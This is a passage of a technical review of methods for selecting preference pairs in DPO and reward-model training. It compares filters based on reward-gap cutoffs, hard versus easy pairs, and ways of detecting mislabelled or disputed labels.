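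Fan and colleagues recommend a cutoff at the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data, built with a strong reward model, and at the 99.9th for "high-gap" data, built with a weaker one. The distinction is doubtful because the gaps in the two groups overlap. At the 90th percentile, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.17 in the two low-gap datasets and 0.22 and 0.16 in the two high-gap ones. A developer with a new dataset could not tell from the gaps which percentile to use, and would have to choose based on which reward model was used to build the data. The evidence for choosing that way comes from four datasets so far.

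Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, use a band with a lower and an upper limit to train models that answer questions about images. The model writes both responses itself, one from a clearer view of the image and one from a degraded view. The filter first checks that both responses are fluent, then computes the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model:

$$M = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

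The filter discards a pair if $M$ is too low, because the reference model would hardly ever write the chosen response, or too high, because the model already strongly favours it. Unlike the per-token gap in *ξ-DPO*, $M$ sums the log-probabilities of all tokens. If each token contributes about −1, making the chosen response 20 tokens longer than the rejected one lowers $M$ by about 20, so the band partly selects pairs by their difference in length.

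A lower limit of this kind can remove a lot of human-labelled data. On a related measure of how well pairs fit the model, 68.3% of pairs in a set of human corrections were negative, compared with 8.5% and 44.2% for the two kinds of pairs the model generated itself. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the model's own responses. Their ablation study removed each kind of pair and each part of the training loss in turn but kept the band, so it does not show how much the band contributed.

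Some projects make exceptions to the cutoff for a particular purpose. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. They wanted to stop the models from repeating the same words until they reached the length limit. For each of 23,726 pages, they collected transcriptions from four models and a reference transcription, and a large language model scored all five. Pairing each transcription with every other gave ten pairs per page, or 237,260 in total.

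Filtering on score gaps, removing outliers and human spot checks reduced these to 49,170 pairs, about 21%. But the team kept looping transcriptions as rejected responses wherever it could. A general rule against extreme gaps might have removed many of them, since a page of repeated words is about as bad as a transcription can be, and these were the examples most needed for training. After DPO, the share of pages on which the 3-billion-parameter model looped fell from 1.61% to 0.20%. Cardoso and colleagues compare the models only before and after DPO, so their results don't separate the effect of keeping the looping transcriptions from that of the rest of the preference data.

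## Does removing hard pairs help or harm training?

Some developers discard the pairs that are hard for a model, expecting it to learn little from them or to learn the wrong thing. Others train only on the hard pairs, because these change the model most. Researchers have published evidence for both practices, but they don't all define "hard" the same way.

Most filters measure how hard a preference pair is by one of two gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The external gap comes from a separate reward model's scores, while the implicit gap comes from a language model's own probabilities. Suppose a pair has an external gap of 3.0 and an implicit gap of −0.5. The reward model predicts that 95% of judgements would favour the chosen response, but the language model's probabilities imply only 38%. A filter that removes hard pairs may therefore keep this pair if it uses the external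 gap and drop it if it uses the implicit gap.

### Removing the pairs a model predicts badly

Gao and colleagues argued for removal because they found that models learn pairs in a consistent order. For pairs outside the training data, they recorded the training step after which a model's implicit gap stayed above 0.4. The order in which 300 test pairs reached that point was much the same across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data.

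Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so the Selective DPO method uses a measure that needs less. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains one model on each half with DPO, and computes each pair's DPO loss under the model that did not train on it. It does this for three random splits, training six models in total, and uses the average of each pair's three losses as its difficulty. This held-out loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the learning order.

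If the models give the example pair an implicit gap of −0.5, its held-out loss is $\log(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.97. Pairs that the models order correctly have a gap above zero and a loss below 0.69, so if the models order more than half of all pairs correctly, the example pair is in the harder half. Selective DPO drops that half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest, from easy to hard.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
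|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is in percentage points of raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, and after correcting for length the gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, so the two sets of runs may differ in more than their data.

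The paper also reports a cleaner test, using four models trained with a learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO. Including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge instead of GPT-4. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results to sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the training order.

To test whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7k, a small curated dataset, and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label noise was not the main cause. But flipping makes the labels more accurate only if more than half of them were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping would leave three-quarters wrong. The result is therefore evidence against most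 hard pairs being mislabelled, but a minority could still have wrong labels that harm training.

A more selective test supports their view better. Flipping only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. These gains are far smaller than those from Selective DPO, although ArmoRM may have missed many wrong labels.

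The examples in the paper suggest that the hard pairs include both mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled pairs with difficult tasks. Two of the three hardest pairs printed from Argilla-7k have wrong labels. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the chosen response adds a long, unrequested description of a ferry route. Three pairs from around the 60th percentile of difficulty have correct labels, but one involves adding very large numbers and another involves translating from Japanese into Filipino. These examples are too few to show how common each kind is.

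The best share of the data to keep also rose with model size. On Argilla-7k, performance peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. The researchers conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. However, the peaks come from curves fitted to scattered results. The hardest pairs also came last in training, so the shift could partly reflect how long each model can train before it overfits.

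### Keeping the largest external gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend keeping pairs with large external gaps. Their argument starts from the fact that most datasets record only one judgement per pair. If annotators would prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, a single label treats $p$ as 1. With $g$ as the gap, the usual loss then differs from the loss that uses the true probability by

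$$\big|-\log\sigma(g) - \big[-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)\big]\big| = (1-p)\,|g|$$

The paper squares this error, averages it over the dataset and splits the result into two factors:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \big[\operatorname{Var}(p) + (1 - E[p])^2\big] \cdot E[g^2]$$

The first factor is small when $p$ is high and similar for all pairs, so Lin and colleagues conclude that large, consistent gaps are best.

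Splitting the average in this way requires $p$ and $g$ to be unrelated, but the paper computes $p$ as $\sigma(g)$, so the error for one pair is $(1-\sigma(g))\,g$. This error is zero at a gap of zero, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a gap of 3, so by this measure the pairs with the smallest gaps do almost no harm.

The gradient better supports the conclusion. A single label makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap wrong by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for an evenly matched pair but only 0.05 at a gap of 3. But if annotators choose at random between evenly matched responses, many of these errors will cancel in a large dataset. The theory therefore justifies testing the filter, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

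In those experiments, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and ranked the same pairs by their absolute score gaps. They trained new reward models on the top-ranked pairs, then used each one to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives the best win rate for each kind of subset and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

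| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The researchers picked these shares by looking at the test results, which makes both kinds of subset look better than they should, but selecting pairs with large gaps also beat random selection at nearly every share they tried. They suggest keeping 50–60% of the pairs, because results generally declined below that. They attribute this decline to pairs with very clear preferences teaching the reward model too simple a preference. DPO gave a similar result. Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 66.8% when trained on all pairs and 73.6% when trained on the 60% with the largest absolute implicit gaps.

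Filtering hardly changed how many test pairs the reward models ordered correctly, but it raised what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response. The reward models trained on filtered data were more confident but not clearly more accurate, and the paper doesn't establish why this improved the language models.

One drawback of using absolute gaps is that the filter keeps the pairs whose labels conflict most with the reward model's scores, because a gap of −3 ranks as high as one of +3. There may be few such pairs, since the reward model was trained on the same labels. In a sample of 512 pairs, GPT-4's preference matched the recorded label in 83% of the fifth with the largest gaps. The example pair, with a gap of 3.0, would almost certainly pass the filter, since the average gap was at most 1.3 before filtering and about 2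 in the best subsets.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied the external gap without the errors of a real reward model by assuming access to an oracle reward model that gives the true scores. They called a pair easy if its gap was large. Easier pairs gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt), especially for small models. Training on only the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or exceeded the results of training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

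Using an oracle rules out the possibility that hard pairs seemed harmful only because a reward model had scored them wrongly. Wibisono and colleagues also report that easy pairs kept their advantage when the scores were noisy, which is closer to what developers face.

### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

The case for keeping hard pairs rests on DPO's weighting, which gives little weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that the most informative pairs have implicit reward gaps near zero, where the model is unsure. Among pairs with gaps of zero or more, those near zero do get the highest weights, up to 0.5.

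However, their filter does not select such pairs, because it ranks pairs by signed gap and keeps the lowest 10%, taking the most negative gaps first. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because the model then prefers the rejected response. If at least 10% of a dataset's pairs have negative gaps, every selected pair will have one. That seems likely, given that Djuhera and colleagues' reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels in most of their DPO datasets. The filter would keep the example pair, at −0.5, unless a tenth of the dataset had lower gaps.

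The researchers computed the gaps with a preference-trained Llama 3 model, using its earlier SFT version as the reference. They then used the selected pairs to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench, and to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO. The DPO columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
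|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The filter did better than random selection in every column. It also beat the three other selection methods on all four datasets in DPO and on three of the four in reward-model training. Its advantage over the full dataset is less clear. Qi and colleagues say that it won in more than 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model results by category, it was ahead in only 11 of 20.

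In DPO, the gain over training on a random tenth of the pairs was only 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a sampling uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way. The gain was consistent in direction across four datasets, which makes a real effect more likely, though a small one. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on every pair.

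The paper's tests with different shares of the data suggest that pairs with the very lowest gaps are harmful. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% of SHP reached 62.8% accuracy, while one trained on the lowest 10% reached 70.6%. The lowest 5% may contain many wrong labels, which the next 5% dilutes. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough for 75.9%. Accuracy was highest at 15% but varied by only about one point between 10% and the full dataset.

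### Combining the two gaps

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found only a weak correlation between external and implicit gaps, so pairs like the example are common. They recommend keeping pairs that score high on both, arguing that labelling errors make a model underestimate preferences. Suppose the true gap is 2, but random errors make it 4 for half the annotators and 0 for the other half. On average they would prefer the better response 74% of the time, so a reward model would learn a gap of about 1.05. The same errors shrink larger gaps proportionally less. With a true gap of 5, the model would learn about 3.7.

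To obtain implicit gaps cheaply, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. A Skywork reward model supplied the external gaps. Their method, called BeeS, converts each gap $m_i$ into a probability by setting a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, clipping the gap to that range and rescaling it. It then combines the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

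With illustrative limits of ±4 for the external gap and ±2 for the implicit gap, the example pair gets probabilities of 0.875 and 0.375, which combine to 0.81. A pair with gaps of 1.5 and 1.0 ranks higher, with a combined probability of 0.87. Deng and colleagues also say that the cutoff should exclude pairs with negative gaps, which would remove the example pair regardless of its combined probability.

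Each measure was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 selected pairs from three datasets, with GPT-4 as judge. TL;DR is a set of human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest external gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Highest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
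| Implicit gaps nearest zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Lowest implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both gaps combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Selecting pairs by either gap alone did worse than random selection on one of the datasets, while combining them did well on all three. Pairs with implicit gaps near zero did slightly worse than random pairs, which is evidence against the idea that uncertain pairs are the most useful. Pairs with the lowest implicit gaps gave very poor results everywhere.

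The model learned these lowest-gap pairs easily. Their training loss fell as quickly as that of the highest-gap pairs, whereas the loss for pairs with gaps near zero levelled off much higher. Learning the labels on the negative-gap pairs made the model worse. A high held-out loss can therefore mean that a label contradicts what the model learns from other pairs, even if the model could easily learn that label.

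Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, instead subtract the implicit gap from the external gap. In theory, the two gaps are equal in a model fully trained by DPO, so the difference measures how much the model still has to learn. For the example pair, the difference is 3.0 − (−0.5), or 3.5.

A wrong label can make this difference very large. In one pair from the paper, the reward model preferred the wrong answer with a gap of 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one and had an implicit gap of −5.5. The difference was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract absolute values and call the result the alignment potential:

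$$M_{AP} = |\text{external gap}| - |\text{implicit gap}|$$

This lowers the mislabelled pair's score to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the filter would probably drop it. The example pair scores 2.5 and would probably stay. In a test on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, selecting the top 40% by alignment potential gave better results than selecting the top 40% by either gap alone, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B.

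The absolute values protect against a wrong label only when the language model's implicit gap strongly favours the response labelled as rejected. If the implicit gap in the mislabelled pair had been −0.1, the score would have been 6.1. The ranking also depends on $\beta$, the DPO constant that multiplies the implicit gap. The filter selects by external gap alone if $\beta$ is very small, and selects the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps if it is very large. Before DPO begins, the model and its reference are normally identical, so every implicit gap is zero and alignment potential equals the size of the external gap. The measure adds information only if the developer uses a different reference or a partly trained model.

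### Where the studies really disagree

The table applies each rule to the example pair, assuming that every method finds the same gaps of 3.0 and −0.5.

| Method | Value for the pair | Pairs it prefers | Probable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | held-out loss of 0.97 | low loss | drop |
| Lin and colleagues | absolute external gap of 3.0 | large gap | keep |
| Wibisono and colleagues | oracle gap of 3.0 | large gap | keep |
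| Qi and colleagues | implicit gap of −0.5 | lowest gap | keep |
| Deng and colleagues | gaps of 3.0 and −0.5 | both gaps high | drop |
| Huang and colleagues | alignment potential of 2.5 | high potential | keep |

Lin and colleagues, who favour easy pairs, and Qi and colleagues, who favour hard ones, would both keep this pair. Gao and colleagues also favour easy pairs but would drop it. When Gao and colleagues compared the definitions on real data, they found that external gaps differed little between pairs with low, medium and high held-out loss. Evidence that large external gaps help therefore does not support removing pairs with a high held-out loss.

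The meaning of the implicit gap depends on the model used to compute it. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues use models trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so a negative gap means the label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. The alignment potential uses the model that is about to be trained, so a large positive gap means that model already strongly favours the preferred response. This may explain why the two combined measures rank some pairs so differently. A pair with an external gap of 3.0 and an implicit gap of 2.8 ranks near the top on Deng and colleagues' measure, but has an alignment potential of only 0.2.

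How well an external reward model's score gap works for selecting pairs depends on the labels used to train the model. On HH-RLHF, Lin and colleagues got good results with a reward model trained on that dataset. Deng and colleagues used the Skywork model, and their selection did slightly worse than random. They suggest that the human preferences in HH-RLHF differ from those the Skywork model had learned.

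Model size accounts for some of the other differences. Besides the peaks found by Gao and colleagues and the oracle result, Deng and colleagues found that training on their selected tenth of UltraFeedback instead of the full dataset raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 6.5 points, but that of a 14-billion-parameter one by only 0.2. Training on the pairs that a filter would remove may harm larger models less. However, size doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues' pairs with the lowest gaps helped a reward model with only 2 billion parameters.

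The share of data kept matters too, and Yeh and Li's removal tests suggest that the best share varies between datasets. Qi and colleagues found that Selective DPO did no better than random selection after length correction, but they kept only 10% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warn that a very small share leaves only the simplest examples. However, when Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 10% of UltraFeedback with the highest implicit gaps, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 19.3%, compared with 12.3% for random pairs.

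The clearest remaining conflict is over pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues found them slightly better than random pairs, while Deng and colleagues found them 46 points worse. Both used the signed gap, so a difference in definition cannot explain this. Deng and colleagues kept about 3% of the dataset, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%, so the smaller selection may have contained a larger share of wrong labels, as the result for the lowest 5% of SHP would suggest. Deng and colleagues also computed the gaps with a small model trained briefly on the same dataset, and they used the selected pairs to train a smaller model than Qi and colleagues did. Running both selection models on the same data and keeping the same share of pairs would show which difference matters.

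The evidence so far favours removing pairs with strongly negative implicit gaps. Deng and colleagues measured damage of between 27 and 52 points on three datasets, while Qi and colleagues measured a benefit of about one point in DPO. The evidence for removing pairs with gaps near zero is weaker, because training on them did only moderately worse than training on random pairs.

### Rare and safety-critical cases

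Most of these experiments evaluate a filter by its average result on general requests, which can hide large losses on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, even though its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than doubled. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the lower score: the filter had removed many mathematical examples, and the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic scoring rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

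For all four datasets Qi and colleagues tested, reward models trained on a tenth of the pairs, selected for difficulty, did worse on RewardBench's reasoning questions than models trained on all pairs. On Skywork, accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the selected tenth. A random tenth gave 63.4%, so most of that loss came from having less data.

The results on safety are more encouraging, but they are also averages. Qi and colleagues' filter improved accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions for all four datasets. Those questions test whether a reward model orders two given responses correctly, not how a language model answers a dangerous request. Lin and colleagues tested three language models, and their filter raised the harmlessness win rate for all of them, for example from 85.9% to 93.4% for Llama-2-7B. They also checked the reward models for sycophancy and other risky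 tendencies. The filtered models showed these tendencies somewhat less overall, although the results fluctuated with the share of data kept.

Neither test isolates rare cases, such as a request that looks routine but would be dangerous to answer. A dataset may contain only a few pairs in which the chosen response refuses such a request, among many in which the chosen response helps. A model trained on the rest of the data would probably predict the labels of those few pairs badly, so a filter based on held-out loss could remove the pairs as hard.

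The damage would barely change an average win rate. If such requests made up 1% of the prompts in AlpacaEval 2, or about eight, a model that went from winning a quarter of those comparisons to winning none would lose only 0.25 points of overall win rate.

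## Can a filter tell a hard example from a wrong label?

A small gap between a model's scores gives a label little support, and a negative gap contradicts it. The label may be wrong, but several kinds of correctly labelled pair can produce the same gap. A cutoff treats all these pairs alike, although each kind needs different handling.

### Four kinds of pair

In a true tie, neither response is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap between their scores across ten reward models was 0.0027. Either label would be arbitrary, so developers should leave such a pair out of ordinary DPO, or mark it as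 a tie and use a training method that allows for ties.

Other pairs have a real difference that is easy to miss. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 48,317 and 76,894, and two responses show the same working but end in 125,211 and 125,201. Only 125,211 is right, but a reward model that has mostly learnt about style will score the two almost equally. Developers should keep such pairs after checking the label, with a calculator in this case or with an expert in other subjects.

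A wrong label marks the worse response as chosen. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found one in a conversation about dating. The user agrees that board games are a great idea and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response talks only about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. If developers are confident that a label is wrong, they should reverse it or remove the pair.

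Finally, people may disagree about which response is better. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, and annotators differed over how much detail they wanted. Neither choice is a mistake, so developers should record how the votes split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who preferred a response as the training target. If three of four annotators prefer a response, its target is 0.75, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry model.

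### How often a flagged label is wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers with noisy DPO data to discard pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. This removes mostly wrong labels only if the reward model is right about most of those pairs.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that are wrong and $a$ the reward model's accuracy, and suppose that its errors are independent of the labellers'. It disagrees with a label either because the label is wrong and the model is right, which happens in a share $\varepsilon a$ of pairs, or because the label is right and the model is wrong, which happens in a share $(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)$. The probability that a flagged label is wrong is therefore

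$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

The table shows what happens to 100 pairs if 20 of the labels are wrong.

| Reward model's accuracy | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels among the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 83% | 1% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 50% | 6% |
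| 60% | 12 | 32 | 27% | 14% |

Most flagged labels are wrong when the reward model is more accurate than the labels, and correct when it is less accurate. A reward model can be very accurate on a whole dataset but only 60% accurate on the hard pairs. If 20% of the hard pairs are mislabelled, most of those it flags will have correct labels. Removing all the flagged pairs would discard 44% of the hard pairs to reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 14%. Flipping the flagged labels would be worse, because it would replace every hard pair's label with the reward model's choice, which is wrong 40% of the time.

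The size of the gap helps here. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities can be trusted, a reward model is right about 95% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3 in either direction and about 60% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.4. For a negative gap $g$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid g) = \sigma\left(-g - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, this gives an 83% chance that a pair's label is wrong at a gap of −3 and a 27% chance at −0.4. The chance exceeds 50% only when the gap is below −1.39, or below −2.20 if 10% of labels are wrong. A filter that drops every pair with a negative gap will therefore discard many pairs whose labels are probably correct.

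Both assumptions behind these figures can fail. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that noise is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. If 40% of the labels on hard pairs were wrong, half the labels flagged by a 60%-accurate model would be wrong, not 27%. Errors shared by annotators and the reward model would lower that proportion. If both favour long answers, the model will agree with the labels that are wrong for that reason, so the filter will miss them.

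Estimates of the share of wrong labels are also unreliable. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The SHP figure seems too high, because Qi and colleagues' reward model trained on all of SHP reached 70.1% on RewardBench, and if 48% of the labels were wrong, they would be little better than random.

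A likely reason for the high figures is that the examples were single responses, not pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs in PrefCleanBench. Annotators may have chosen a mediocre response because the alternative was worse, and a classifier given only the mediocre response cannot predict that choice. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) measured this difficulty with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe was 5 to 15 points less accurate at classifying single responses as chosen or rejected than at comparing two.

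### Why more reward models add little

A majority vote of three models with independent errors, each 60% accurate, is right 64.8% of the time. This raises the share of flagged labels that are wrong only from 27% to 32%. It would take 17 such models to reach 80% accuracy, where half the flagged labels are wrong. If the three models instead make their errors on the same pairs, the share stays at 27%.

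Wang and colleagues made an early and influential attempt to measure label quality with several models. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, all from Llama 2 7B and on the same data in different random orders, so the models presumably shared many errors. To measure preference strength, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

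To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label in 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The ensemble therefore identified labels that GPT-4 also rejected, but only among the pairs with the lowest gaps, and those 500 were about 3% of the roughly 17,000 validation pairs. Near zero, where the hard pairs are, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels only slightly more often than chance, and that doesn't show whether GPT-4 or the original label was right.

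### Flipping, soft labels and adaptive margins

The same study tested three ways to correct the training data instead of filtering it. Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Soft labels, also called label smoothing, replace a certain label with one that is probably right. If $g$ is the gap and $\alpha$ the assumed chance of an error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g) - \alpha\log\sigma(-g)$$

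With $\alpha = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, so training no longer rewards ever larger gaps.

An adaptive margin asks for a larger gap where the ensemble's average gap $\hat\mu$ is larger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g - \hat\mu)$$

(The paper prints the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but its description fits this version.) A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 still has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary loss. A negative margin reduces the loss, so the model is pushed less strongly to learn a suspect label. At a gap of −2, a margin of −2 reduces the loss from 2.13 to 0.69.

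Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average gap, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. They tested the corrections on parts of the lowest, ambiguous and highest bands.

| Band | Trained on the band alone | Effect of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance | Flipping gave a clear improvement; soft labels also reduced the harm in the lowest tenth |
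| 20–40% | About chance | Soft labels did almost nothing; a margin helped slightly |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best of the ten | Soft labels helped, a margin alone helped little, and the two together worked best |

The strongest pairs needed soft labels because the model learnt them too quickly. Its training loss soon fell almost to zero, and Wang and colleagues believe it was relying on superficial patterns.

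On the full dataset, the ordinary loss and the margin alone did best on the original validation labels. On validation sets that GPT-4 had relabelled or confirmed, the methods that also flipped or softened suspect labels were more stable and better overall. So the ranking depends on which labels are treated as correct. In reinforcement learning, GPT-4 judged that all the corrected reward models led to clearly more harmless answers, with a smaller gain in helpfulness.

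PrefCleanBench later found that removal usually beats flipping, and flipping also did badly in Gao and colleagues' test. The probability calculation may explain why the results differ. Flipping will correct far more labels than it spoils where GPT-4 rejects 84% of them, provided GPT-4 is mostly right. But it will spoil more than it corrects if most of the labels are already correct.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from data recording which of two preferences is stronger. The model must give the stronger preference at least as large a gap as the weaker one. This avoids having to put a number on each preference, but it requires new judgements.

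### When annotators disagree

The calculation assumes that every pair has a correct label, but many do not. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref and the complete HelpSteer2, which includes the disputed pairs that the published version omits. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight.

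The researchers sorted samples of these disputes by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differing preferences about the amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Formatting, underspecified prompts and refusals were also common causes. Overall, taste or an unclear request contributed to more than 75% of the disputes.

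Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did not tend to give smaller gaps to disputed pairs, meaning those with strong preferences on both sides. They ranked pairs from the smallest absolute gap to the largest and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random disputed pair ranks ahead of a random other pair. Guessing scores 0.5. All the ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

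A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average score gap between the two responses of 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. For strongly disputed pairs the average was 1.34, much closer to the figure for agreed winners than to the figure for ties. If annotators split evenly on a pair and the dataset records only one person's choice, the label will contradict the reward model half the time, often by a wide margin, and the filter will treat an honest preference as a probable mistake.

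Reward models that predict the spread of annotators' opinions as well as the average did better at telling disputed pairs from clear ones, with AUROC values between 0.55 and 0.65, but even the best would still confuse many of them. These models also need training data that includes every annotator's judgement.

Yeh and colleagues re-annotated part of HH-RLHF and examined why its labels were unreliable. They attributed 37% of cases with low annotator agreement to different thresholds, such as how useful an answer must be to count as helpful. Another 29% came from different criteria, such as whether to answer at once or ask a question first, and 28% from subjective requests. Only 2% were labelling mistakes.

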